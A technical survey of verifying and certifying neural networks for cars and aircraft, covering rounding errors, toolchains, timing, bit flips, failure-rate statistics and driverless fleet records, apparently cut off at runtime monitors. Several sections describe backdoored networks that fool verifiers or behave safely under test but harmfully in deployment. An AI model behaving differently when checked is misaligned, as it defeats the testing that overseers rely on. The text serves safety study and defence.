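A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and an exponent that sets its size. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1$$

With real numbers, both answers are 1. A network might compute $y = 10^8x_1 + x_2 - 10^8x_1$. A verifier that uses real arithmetic simplifies this to $y = x_2$ and proves that $y$ is at least 0.5 whenever $x_2$ is. But a program that evaluates the original formula from left to right outputs 0 at the input (1, 1), so the proven bound does not hold for the program.

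Training rarely produces weights like these, and ordinary rounding errors are much smaller. When a unit adds $n$ products, the standard bound on the error is roughly

$$n\,u\,\sum_{j=1}^{n}|w_j x_j|$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ for 32-bit numbers. For a thousand products whose sizes add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.0006. For 16-bit floating-point numbers, $u$ is about 0.0005 and the same bound is nearly 5, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. Actual errors are usually far below the bound because they partly cancel, but a proof cannot rely on that.

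### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked small image classifiers that a complete verifier called MIPVerify had found robust. They dimmed a test image until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to changing the classification, and randomly adjusted its pixels by up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ of their range, hoping that rounding error would change it.

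They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the same network, all included in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the program misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out. The Winograd method, which saves multiplications but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82, so whether the proof was false depended on which library routine the computer used.

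These images were tuned to lie at the limit of what could be proved, so a camera is unlikely to produce one by chance. A dishonest supplier is a bigger concern. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, hid a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel was brighter than 5% of its range, the network added one to its answer, so a 3 became a 4. The backdoor depended on a unit that computed $\omega - \omega + 1$, with $\omega$ set to $10^{17}$. When the network ran, it added the 1 last and got 1. The solver inside MIPVerify rounded the 1 away and calculated that the unit never switched on. MIPVerify therefore reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same as for the clean network, when the true figure was 100%.

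A weight of $10^{17}$ is easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues could also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. They defended against the backdoor by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This left accuracy unchanged but disrupted the exact cancellation, which either disabled the backdoor or made it visible to the verifier on most test images.

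That attack exploited the verifier's own arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a later backdoor, by Szász and colleagues, that exploits the computer on which the network runs. Their networks detect features such as the order of additions or the number format, and behave differently when those features match the ones the attacker chose. A network can therefore be harmless on the machine where an authority tests it but harmful in the car. Even a verifier that perfectly bounds the real-number result will miss this, and the attack worked against every verifier Szász and colleagues tried.

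### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray tested whether loose bounds protect a verifier from tiny errors, as one might expect when the verifier needs a wide margin. The method under test calculates one number $L$, the most that the gap between two classes' scores can change per unit of distance between inputs. An image is robust within distance $\varepsilon$ if its gap is larger than $L\varepsilon$. The tool worked in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it.

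For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about a millionth, far too small to matter. At the usual distances, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In real arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. The altered network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the tool certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. But 24 of those certificates were false, because rounding the large numbers had erased the small differences that decided the answer. For a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

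To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the input set, and requires the gap to cover this as well. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual rounding error on each image, which tightens the bound.

| Images | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, calculated error | 32-bit, partly measured error |
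|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Allowing for 32-bit rounding therefore has little downside for most of these networks, and each check takes milliseconds. However, the method certifies nothing with 16-bit floating-point numbers. It also doesn't yet cover the special operations and routines of accelerators, which are chips built for neural-network arithmetic.

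Most leading verifiers assume real arithmetic. Murray lists alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among them. Another approach is to translate the network into C code and give it to a program verifier that models floating-point numbers exactly. But these program verifiers solved few problems on a benchmark with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

### What counts as a counterexample

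Rounding also makes it hard to judge verifiers. Earlier VNN-COMP competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints by up to a small tolerance. Suppose a property holds for every pixel change up to 0.1 but fails at 0.10001. One tool could correctly prove the property while another returned the input at 0.10001 as a counterexample, and the organisers might have to accept both answers.

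For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks stored in the common ONNX format. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could prove another tool wrong. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its result could not be used to penalise a rival that had reported a proof.

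The organisers call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output is not the real-number result that most verifiers analyse. A counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one computer and invalid on another. Standardising the software makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but such cases still have no answer that holds for every implementation. A certification authority can use a more definite reference, the program and chip that the manufacturer will install.

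### From model file to chip

A trained network passes through several tools before it reaches that chip. An exporter writes it to a file, usually in ONNX format, which lists the operations, their connections and the weights. A code generator or deployment framework turns the file into a program, which a compiler translates into machine instructions. On an accelerator, the program also calls the chip maker's library, which may choose among several routines, such as the Winograd method, for the same operation.

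Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels at which engineers can describe a network. Each level fixes something that the one above leaves open.

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | The formula for each operation |
| Number formats | The type of each number, and what happens when a result is too large for it |
| Operations | The order of every addition and multiplication, and how to approximate functions such as the exponential |
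| Execution | The register and arithmetic unit for each step, and the direction of rounding |

ONNX mostly describes the first level. It records number types but not what happens when a result overflows. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, where the largest value is 127, a chip might turn 127 + 1 into −128 or keep it at 127, and either result is consistent with the ONNX file.

The compiler can change a network's results by using the fused multiply-add instruction found on many chips, which computes $x \times y + z$ and rounds once instead of twice. With three decimal digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused version subtracts 5.60 from the exact product, 5.6088, and gets 0.0088, which is more accurate.

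*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power. The team required the installed program to match the trained model bit for bit. They built nine versions for two avionics processors, using different compilers, settings and number formats. Eight matched on the test data. The ninth differed because its compiler had used fused multiply-add, and a stricter compiler setting removed the difference.

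An exact match lets engineers transfer their earlier test results to the aircraft, at least for the inputs they compared. In their 2025 paper, Valot and colleagues proposed a looser rule for when an exact match is too expensive. Engineers first work out how far the outputs can move before any performance requirement fails. For an earlier weight estimator, the limit was 0.008 on the network's output scale. The 32-bit program on the aircraft's processor differed from the trained model by at most $7 \times 10^{-7}$, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. Versions using a shortened 16-bit floating-point format (bfloat16) or 12-bit integers differed by about 0.02 and failed.

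Both methods compare outputs only on test inputs, so neither proves that the program matches on every input. They still provide useful evidence, because a compiler that reorders additions or fuses instructions usually does so throughout the network, which will probably change the outputs for some of the test inputs.

### Making the path traceable

Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, point out that deployment frameworks are designed for convenience and speed. An auditor needs to trace each instruction back to the trained model, which is harder after a framework has merged and rearranged the operations.

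One remedy is a stricter file format. A working group formed in 2024 to define the exact meaning of a subset of ONNX for safety-related uses, but Roy and colleagues note that by 2026 it had announced no release date. The helicopter team objects that few machine learning developers use the new format, and that fixing the algorithm for each operation rules out optimisations for particular chips. This criticism deserves attention because Nicolas Valot, a member of the team, also co-wrote a paper presenting the format. But those optimisations are often the reason results change, so a developer may have to give up some speed to get a predictable program.

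ACETONE, a tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, replaces the deployment framework. It turns a trained network into plain C code that engineers can trace to the network's description and whose running time they can bound (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, *ACETONE*). In 2025, Valot and colleagues tested ACETONE's code for a small network that estimates loads on an aircraft. On a real avionics chip, the code's outputs stayed within $7 \times 10^{-7}$ of the trained model's. The tool accepts only some kinds of network, and until a recent extension its code ran on a single processor core.

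A more radical approach makes the chip's arithmetic behave like real arithmetic. Kushner and colleagues propose calculating the leading digits of each number first and adding more only when a decision depends on them. The first block of digits is usually enough for a ReLU, but across their whole example network, 7.7% of 8.92 million comparisons needed more than one block. One comparison took 1,151 blocks because the two values were exactly equal, so extra digits could never show which was larger.

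Their software works but has considerable overhead, so they are designing hardware based on a systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic units that pass results to their neighbours. Until that hardware exists, nobody knows whether the method is fast enough for a car. The range from one block to 1,151 would also make it hard to guarantee that the method meets a deadline.

### What integers fix

Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits, so the order doesn't matter. For example, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ is 1 in 32-bit integers. A compiler can rearrange the sums or divide them among several cores without changing the answer. All four 16-bit integer versions of the helicopter network matched the trained model, whatever the processor, compiler or settings. Jia and Rinard likewise recommend restricting a network to evenly spaced values, so that moving each result to the nearest allowed value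 removes any small rounding error.

Overflow can make the result depend on the order of operations again. Suppose a chip caps 8-bit results at 127. Then $(100 + 100) - 100$ gives 27, while $(100 - 100) + 100$ gives 100. Chips usually keep totals in 32 bits, which avoids this unless the totals themselves overflow. The helicopter team changed its network so that internal values could not grow without limit, then used interval arithmetic to prove that these values fit their number formats.

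When the program rounds the 32-bit totals for the next layer, one library may round 2.5 to 2 and another may round it to 3. Engineers therefore have to specify the rounding rule as well as the weights. The proof still has to be about the integer network, because exact sums don't undo quantisation errors.

### When the right answer comes too late

The detector receives an image every 33 milliseconds. If it needs 40 milliseconds for each and processes them all in order, it falls further and further behind. After ten seconds it is scoring images that are 1.7 seconds old, and at 50 km/h the car has travelled 23 metres in that time. Each score may be exactly as proved, but it reaches the brakes too late. Skipping images prevents the backlog, though the detector then misses whatever appears only in the skipped ones.

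Engineers need the worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long the program can take for any input and any state of the computer. Measurements give only the longest time seen so far. Static analysis examines every path through the program and adds up the worst time for each instruction, including delays when data is not in the cache (the processor's small, fast memory).

Neural networks suit timing analysis better than most programs because their loops run a fixed number of times, and an image with a pedestrian needs the same multiplications as one without. But the time each calculation takes can vary. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a small self-driving racing car whose network had to issue a command every 100 milliseconds. Floating-point calculations took an unpredictable time on its processor, so the developers could not guarantee that the network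 would meet the deadline without a special arithmetic library.

Using several cores shortens the calculation but makes its timing harder to guarantee. Suppose two branches of a network take 4 and 3 milliseconds, and a final layer that combines them takes 2. One core needs 9 milliseconds. Two cores can run the branches at the same time and finish after 6, if passing the shorter branch's result to the other core takes 1 millisecond. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, plan such schedules in advance, giving each layer a fixed core and place in the sequence.

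The cores share memory, however, so one may have to wait while another uses it. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues allow for these delays with a safety margin rather than analysing them in detail. Chips that combine cores with accelerators have more parts competing for memory. Lesage, Boniol and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures*, explain that designers share resources on these chips to save space, weight and power. This means a program unrelated to braking could delay the detector. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues judge that aviation is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators, and recommend ordinary multi-core processors for small and medium-sized networks.

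The helicopter team set a limit of 1 millisecond per estimate and measured the network's speed on both processors. They left the calculation of worst-case execution time, which has to account for caches and other cores, to a full development project. Their measurements show that speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, but a certification authority would still need the worst-case figure.

### Bit flips in memory

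Radiation or an ageing part can flip a bit in a stored weight while the car is driving, so the network no longer matches the one the engineers verified. The size of the error depends on which bit flips and on the number format. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the highest exponent bit of the weight 0.083 turns it into about $3 \times 10^{37}$. In the 8-bit format from the quantisation example, the same weight is stored as 68, which represents 0.08. Flipping its highest bit gives 196, which represents 1.36. This error is still serious, but no single flip in this format can change a weight by more than 1.28.

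Rakin, He and Fan measured in 2019 how flipped bits affect an 8-bit image classifier. Flipping 100 random bits out of 93 million reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they searched for the most damaging bits, 13 flips reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Random faults are thus much less dangerous than deliberate ones, although a small average loss in accuracy may still include missed pedestrians.

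In the same year, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues studied networks stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. In some, nearly half of the weights had at least one bit that, if flipped alone, would reduce accuracy by more than a tenth. Flips in the exponent caused most of the damage, so storing weights as integers, which have no exponent, greatly limits the harm from a single random flip.

The usual protection for memory is an error-correcting code. For every 64 bits of data, the memory typically stores 8 extra bits, which allow it to correct one flipped bit and detect two. A checksum, a number calculated from all the weights, can reveal whether any weight has changed. The helicopter computer checks one when it starts up, but this check would not detect a flip later in the flight unless the program repeated it.

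Neither method catches a fault in the circuits that do the arithmetic. To guard against such faults, designers can run the calculation twice and compare the results, or run it three times and take the majority result. Tripling a whole accelerator takes a lot of hardware, so Kushner and colleagues propose tripling only the circuits for the most significant bits, where an error does the most harm. A less demanding check is to process a stored image at regular intervals and compare the score with the known answer. This can reveal a permanently damaged multiplier but usually misses a momentary fault.

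Comparing results from two chips is simplest when fault-free chips always agree exactly. If the chips add floating-point numbers in different orders, their scores can differ even when neither chip is faulty, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which may also hide small faults. Integer arithmetic, or a fixed order of operations, allows an exact comparison.

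## Estimating how often the system fails

Proofs, tests and careful hardware design still leave some failures, and the sixth claim is that these are rare enough. Checking this claim requires a failure rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. Developers seldom know this rate, but they usually know the network's test accuracy and sometimes the share of test images for which a verifier has proved robustness.

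### Why accuracy is not a failure rate

The miss rate measured in a test depends on the mix of images that the developers chose. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary daylight and 20% when the sun is low. On a test set of 9,000 ordinary images and 1,000 low-sun images, its miss rate is 2.9%. It would be 1.4% in a town where the sun is low in 2% of drivers' encounters with pedestrians, and 8.6% on a westbound evening commute where the sun is low in 40% of them.

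The failure rate $\lambda$ adds up the contributions of all situations:

$$\lambda = \sum_i r_i\, p_i$$

Here $r_i$ is how many times an hour situation $i$ arises, and $p_i$ is the probability that the system then fails dangerously. Tests can estimate the $p_i$, but the $r_i$ have to come from records of real driving.

The share of images proved robust is even harder to convert into a failure rate. If a verifier proves robustness for 60% of test images, the network may still classify the other 40% correctly. Each proof covers only a tiny set of images around one test image, and a camera on the road will almost never record an image inside one of these sets.

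A proof can reduce the need for testing if it covers a known share of operation. If engineers prove a collision avoidance system safe in situations that make up 90% of flight time, it can fail only in the other 10%. The overall target allows a failure rate ten times higher there, so a tenth of the test hours is enough. This saves time only if the engineers can seek out the unproven situations, because waiting for them to arise in ordinary flight would take as many hours as before.

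### The limit after a test without failures

Suppose the system fails at a constant average rate $\lambda$, independently of when it last failed. The probability of no failure in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. At a rate of $3/T$, this is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the probability of at least one failure would be more than 95%. After $T$ hours without failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore about $3/T$.

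ISO 26262 suggests a rate below $10^{-8}$ per hour for random hardware faults at ASIL D. Showing a rate that low thus takes $3 \times 10^8$ hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 20 hours a day covers 21.9 million hours a year, so it would need nearly 14 years. For the aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the same fleet would need 137 years.

The result also requires that the test roads resemble the roads where customers will drive, that somebody notices every failure, and that the software stays the same throughout testing.

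### From missed frames to missed pedestrians

A single missed frame rarely matters, so engineers have to decide which error patterns are dangerous. Suppose ten misses in a row are dangerous. At 30 frames a second, they last a third of a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres in that time.

If the detector misses 10% of frames and the misses are independent, a given frame starts a run of at least ten misses with probability $0.9 \times 0.1^{10}$, where 0.9 is the probability that the previous frame was a detection. An hour with a pedestrian ahead has 108,000 frames, so such runs start about $10^{-5}$ times an hour. The braking system therefore seems very reliable even though the detector is mediocre.

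But consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat and light, so misses tend to cluster. Suppose the frame after a miss is also a miss with probability 0.9, while the overall miss rate stays at 10%. Runs of misses then start in 1% of frames, and 39% of them last ten frames or more. That is about 420 dangerous runs an hour, some 40 million times the first estimate, even though the accuracy per frame is the same.

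Developers therefore have to measure runs of misses directly, on video of many different people. SMIRK may miss at most 7% of images, and in 99% of five-image sequences it must miss no more than one. The second requirement is stricter. Even if misses were independent, a detector that missed 7% of images would miss no more than one in only 96% of sequences.

### The case that testing cannot reach the strictest targets

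Researchers made this argument about ordinary software long before cars contained neural networks. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed to fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. If the system processes ten inputs a second, it is allowed to fail on about three inputs in $10^{15}$. At that rate, a single failure would take 10 billion hours to appear on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

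Developers could instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability had fallen from 98% per input to 0.08% over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In their data from a command and control system, twelve times as much testing made the expected time to the next failure less than four times as long.

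Another approach is for separate teams to write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the majority fails about once in 300 billion runs. At one run a second, that is about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Such tests can refute independence, but to confirm it at the required level, engineers would have to rule out very rare joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others for every version. For example, two detectors trained by different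 companies may well both miss someone wearing grey at dusk.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should believe after a test without failures. Starting from a form of complete ignorance, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If an assessor starts out knowing nothing about a system's reliability, 1,000 hours of operation without failure leave an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. The assessor can be much more confident than this only if they were already confident before the test. A good record with earlier products helps only slightly. On the same assumption of initial ignorance, after eight successful projects out of eight, the expected chance that the ninth succeeds is 90%. This suggests that even if developers achieved very high reliability, nobody would know until the product had been in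 use for a very long time. One option is to design the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time never allowed a plant's safety case to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies similar statistics to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which 96 deaths would be expected.

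These arguments concern what testing alone can establish before release. They do not rule out using other evidence, efficient simulation, or data from cars already in service.

### Three ways to need fewer miles

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with earlier confidence but assumes as little as possible about that confidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from a claim by an expert who cannot be certain of it. Suppose assessors have confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\lambda_1 = 10^{-9}$ per hour, and the car must achieve $\lambda_2 = 10^{-8}$. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the rate is exactly $\lambda_1$ with probability $\theta$, and otherwise just above $\lambda_2$. After $T$ hours without failure, the confidence that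 the car meets its target is then at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\lambda_1 T}}{\theta e^{-\lambda_1 T} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-\lambda_2 T}}$$

If $\theta$ is 90%, reaching 95% confidence takes 83 million hours, or just under four years for the fleet of 3,000 cars. If $\theta$ is 50%, it takes 330 million hours, slightly more than the simple bound requires. The method's assumptions are explicit, but most of the confidence has to come from the assessors' prior judgement. Proofs and records of careful development can support that judgement, but they seem unlikely to justify 90% confidence in a camera network whose specification is incomplete.

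Rare-event simulation makes dangerous situations more common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars once in 10,000 hours of driving. Engineers simulate this once in 10 hours and count each resulting crash as one thousandth of a crash. Five crashes in 1,000 simulated hours then give an estimate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. Ordinary simulation would need about 200,000 hours to produce one such crash. However, if children actually run out once in 1,000 hours, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The simulator's images and road users must also be realistic, and engineers can't make a situation more common if they never thought of it.

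Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had six of the 14 abilities they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found dangerous scenarios that nobody had known about. This shows that such an assessment can expose a poor system, but it is much weaker evidence that the method could confirm that a system is very good, because a crash rate this high would also show up in a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation.

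The remaining option is to count events less severe than deaths. Kalra and Paddock give rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers. A fleet could show that it matches the injury rate after about 4 million miles without an injury, and the crash rate after about 1.6 million miles without a crash. Extending the result to deaths assumes that severe crashes become rarer in proportion to mild ones, but a car that never bumps into anything while parking could still have a rare fault that appears only at high speed.

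### What generalisation bounds deliver

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the extra error on new data that EASA's guidance asks developers to allow for. One of the simplest bounds covers every network that $b$ bits of weights can describe. With 95% confidence, after training on $n$ independently drawn examples, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

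An ACAS Xu network with 13,000 8-bit weights has 104,000 bits, so with ten million examples the bound is 6 percentage points. The pedestrian detector has 56 million bits, and with a million images its bound is 440 percentage points. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, an assessor learns nothing from the detector's bound.

Researchers have found tighter bounds, but large networks remain difficult. EASA commissioned the MLEAP project to try several of these bounds on aviation tasks. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. They warned that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with how well it generalises. They also noted that bounds depend on assumptions about data quality, and recommended adding statistical tests, simulation and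 analysis of the remaining errors.

Test images that nobody used to train or choose the network avoid much of the problem. With such images, $b$ drops out of the formula, and 10,000 of them limit the gap between measured and true error to 1.2 percentage points. But like the more complicated bounds, this one applies to the average error per image on data similar to the test set. Converting that into dangerous failures per hour also requires knowing how often each situation occurs and how long runs of misses last.

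### A proposed statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certificates that state a failure probability. An authority first sets the highest acceptable probability $\delta$ and the range of disturbances $\varepsilon$, such as glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The developer then tests whether the network's failure probability stays within $\delta$ under those disturbances, without needing access to its weights.

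1. Choose images that the network classifies correctly, and apply random disturbances from the range to each.
2. Record the network's highest confidence in any wrong class for each disturbed image.
3. Check that these values follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong class exceeds a set confidence.
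5. Average the results over the images, and add an allowance for having tested only a sample of them.

Separating the choice of risk from its measurement is an improvement because the public can see and dispute the number. The method's estimates on ACAS Xu networks came within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour, but they report no measurements for it. For a probability of $10^{-9}$, the threshold must lie six standard deviations above the average. A thousand samples seldom contain a value more than about three standard deviations above the average, so the result depends on the fitted curve in a region without data, where agreement within 1% does not test it.

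In the last step, Levy and Perl calculate the allowance with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can be from the true average. For an allowance of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, this method requires about $2 \times 10^{18}$ images. A computer that processed a billion images a second would need more than 70 years to get through them.

The units also don't match, because the procedure calculates a probability per disturbed image while the target is per hour. Because the procedure starts with correctly classified images, it leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses without any disturbance. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can overlook a narrow set of dangerous inputs and that the certificate doesn't apply outside the chosen range. For moderate targets, such as one error in a thousand disturbed images, the method could provide useful evidence.

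### The record of driverless fleets

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the best-documented fleet of driverless taxis. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

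| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 78 | 435 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Any injury | 185 | 1,030 | 82% | 79–84% |

The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for error in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is larger. The results have been stable: Waymo put the three reductions at 92%, 83% and 82% through December 2025, after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave 94%, 82% and 82% through March 2026, after 220 million. The reduction was larger for severe crashes than for mild ones, so in this case the ratio of severe to mild crashes is lower for Waymo than for human drivers.

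In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. With only about 64 Waymo crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 76%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that these were crashes serious enough to report to the police, and that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in one of the four cities, Austin. Waymo opened its Austin service to the public only in 2025, so that figure is probably based on few miles, but it is still a reason not to assume that results from one city apply to another.

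Insurance claims avoid some differences in how people and companies report crashes. Waymo's study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance.

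Comparisons based on crash reports depend heavily on the figures used for human drivers. People don't report every minor crash, while companies must report theirs to the US government. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) tries to make the data more comparable by applying upper and lower limits for which human and driverless crashes count as reportable to the police.

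There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate, but it is not yet clear whether they also have fewer deaths. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely be enough to show an improvement. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results may not apply to snow, country roads or another company's cars.

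They also don't confirm a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which is 28 times too high. Crash counts also reflect the performance of the whole car, including all its sensors and backup systems, so they show little about how often any one network fails.

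### How much evidence survives an update

Developers regularly change the software of driverless cars, so a record of 271 million miles covers many versions. This matters because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one may be.

The strictest approach is to restart the count after every update. If the fleet of 3,000 cars gets new software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million hours. If a version has no failures in that time, the upper limit on its failure rate is $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, and further months of driving wouldn't lower this limit because each would use a new version. Even Waymo, which drives about 4 million miles a week, would need to keep one version for 16 months to cover 275 million miles.

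Counting all the old miles is too lenient, because it assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is what the developer should be showing. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate, based on fresh samples, after every material update. That is feasible for estimating error rates per image, but not for estimating the rate of rare crashes.

A compromise is to measure how much the update changes the system's decisions. Suppose the old braking system drove 10 million hours without a dangerous failure, so its failure rate is below $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour with 95% confidence. Engineers then run the new version on a million hours of representative recordings and find that it brakes in the same cases as the old one, so the rate of changed decisions is below $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, also with 95% confidence. Any dangerous failure of the new version either would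 also have occurred with the old version or results from a changed decision. The new version's failure rate is therefore below the sum of the two limits, $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, with at least 90% confidence, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. More recordings would lower this figure without putting more cars on the road.

For small networks, a proof that the two versions always stay within the margin could replace the recordings.

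However, most updates are meant to change some decisions, and people have to judge each difference, such as when the new version brakes for a pedestrian the old one missed. The recordings also can't show what would have happened after a different decision. If the car had braked earlier, the driver behind might have reacted differently, and the cameras would have recorded a different scene.

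## Monitors and backup systems

Road tests cannot show that a camera network fails less than once in a hundred million hours, so engineers often add a simpler system that takes over when the network fails. The fifth claim, that operation stays within the assumed conditions, also needs a safeguard because conditions can change during a drive. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the network or the machine during operation and triggers a safe response if it detects a problem. If the monitor and the response are simple enough to verify, the network may not need certification to the highest level.

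### The Simplex pattern

The best-known arrangement of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching control of the machine between them.

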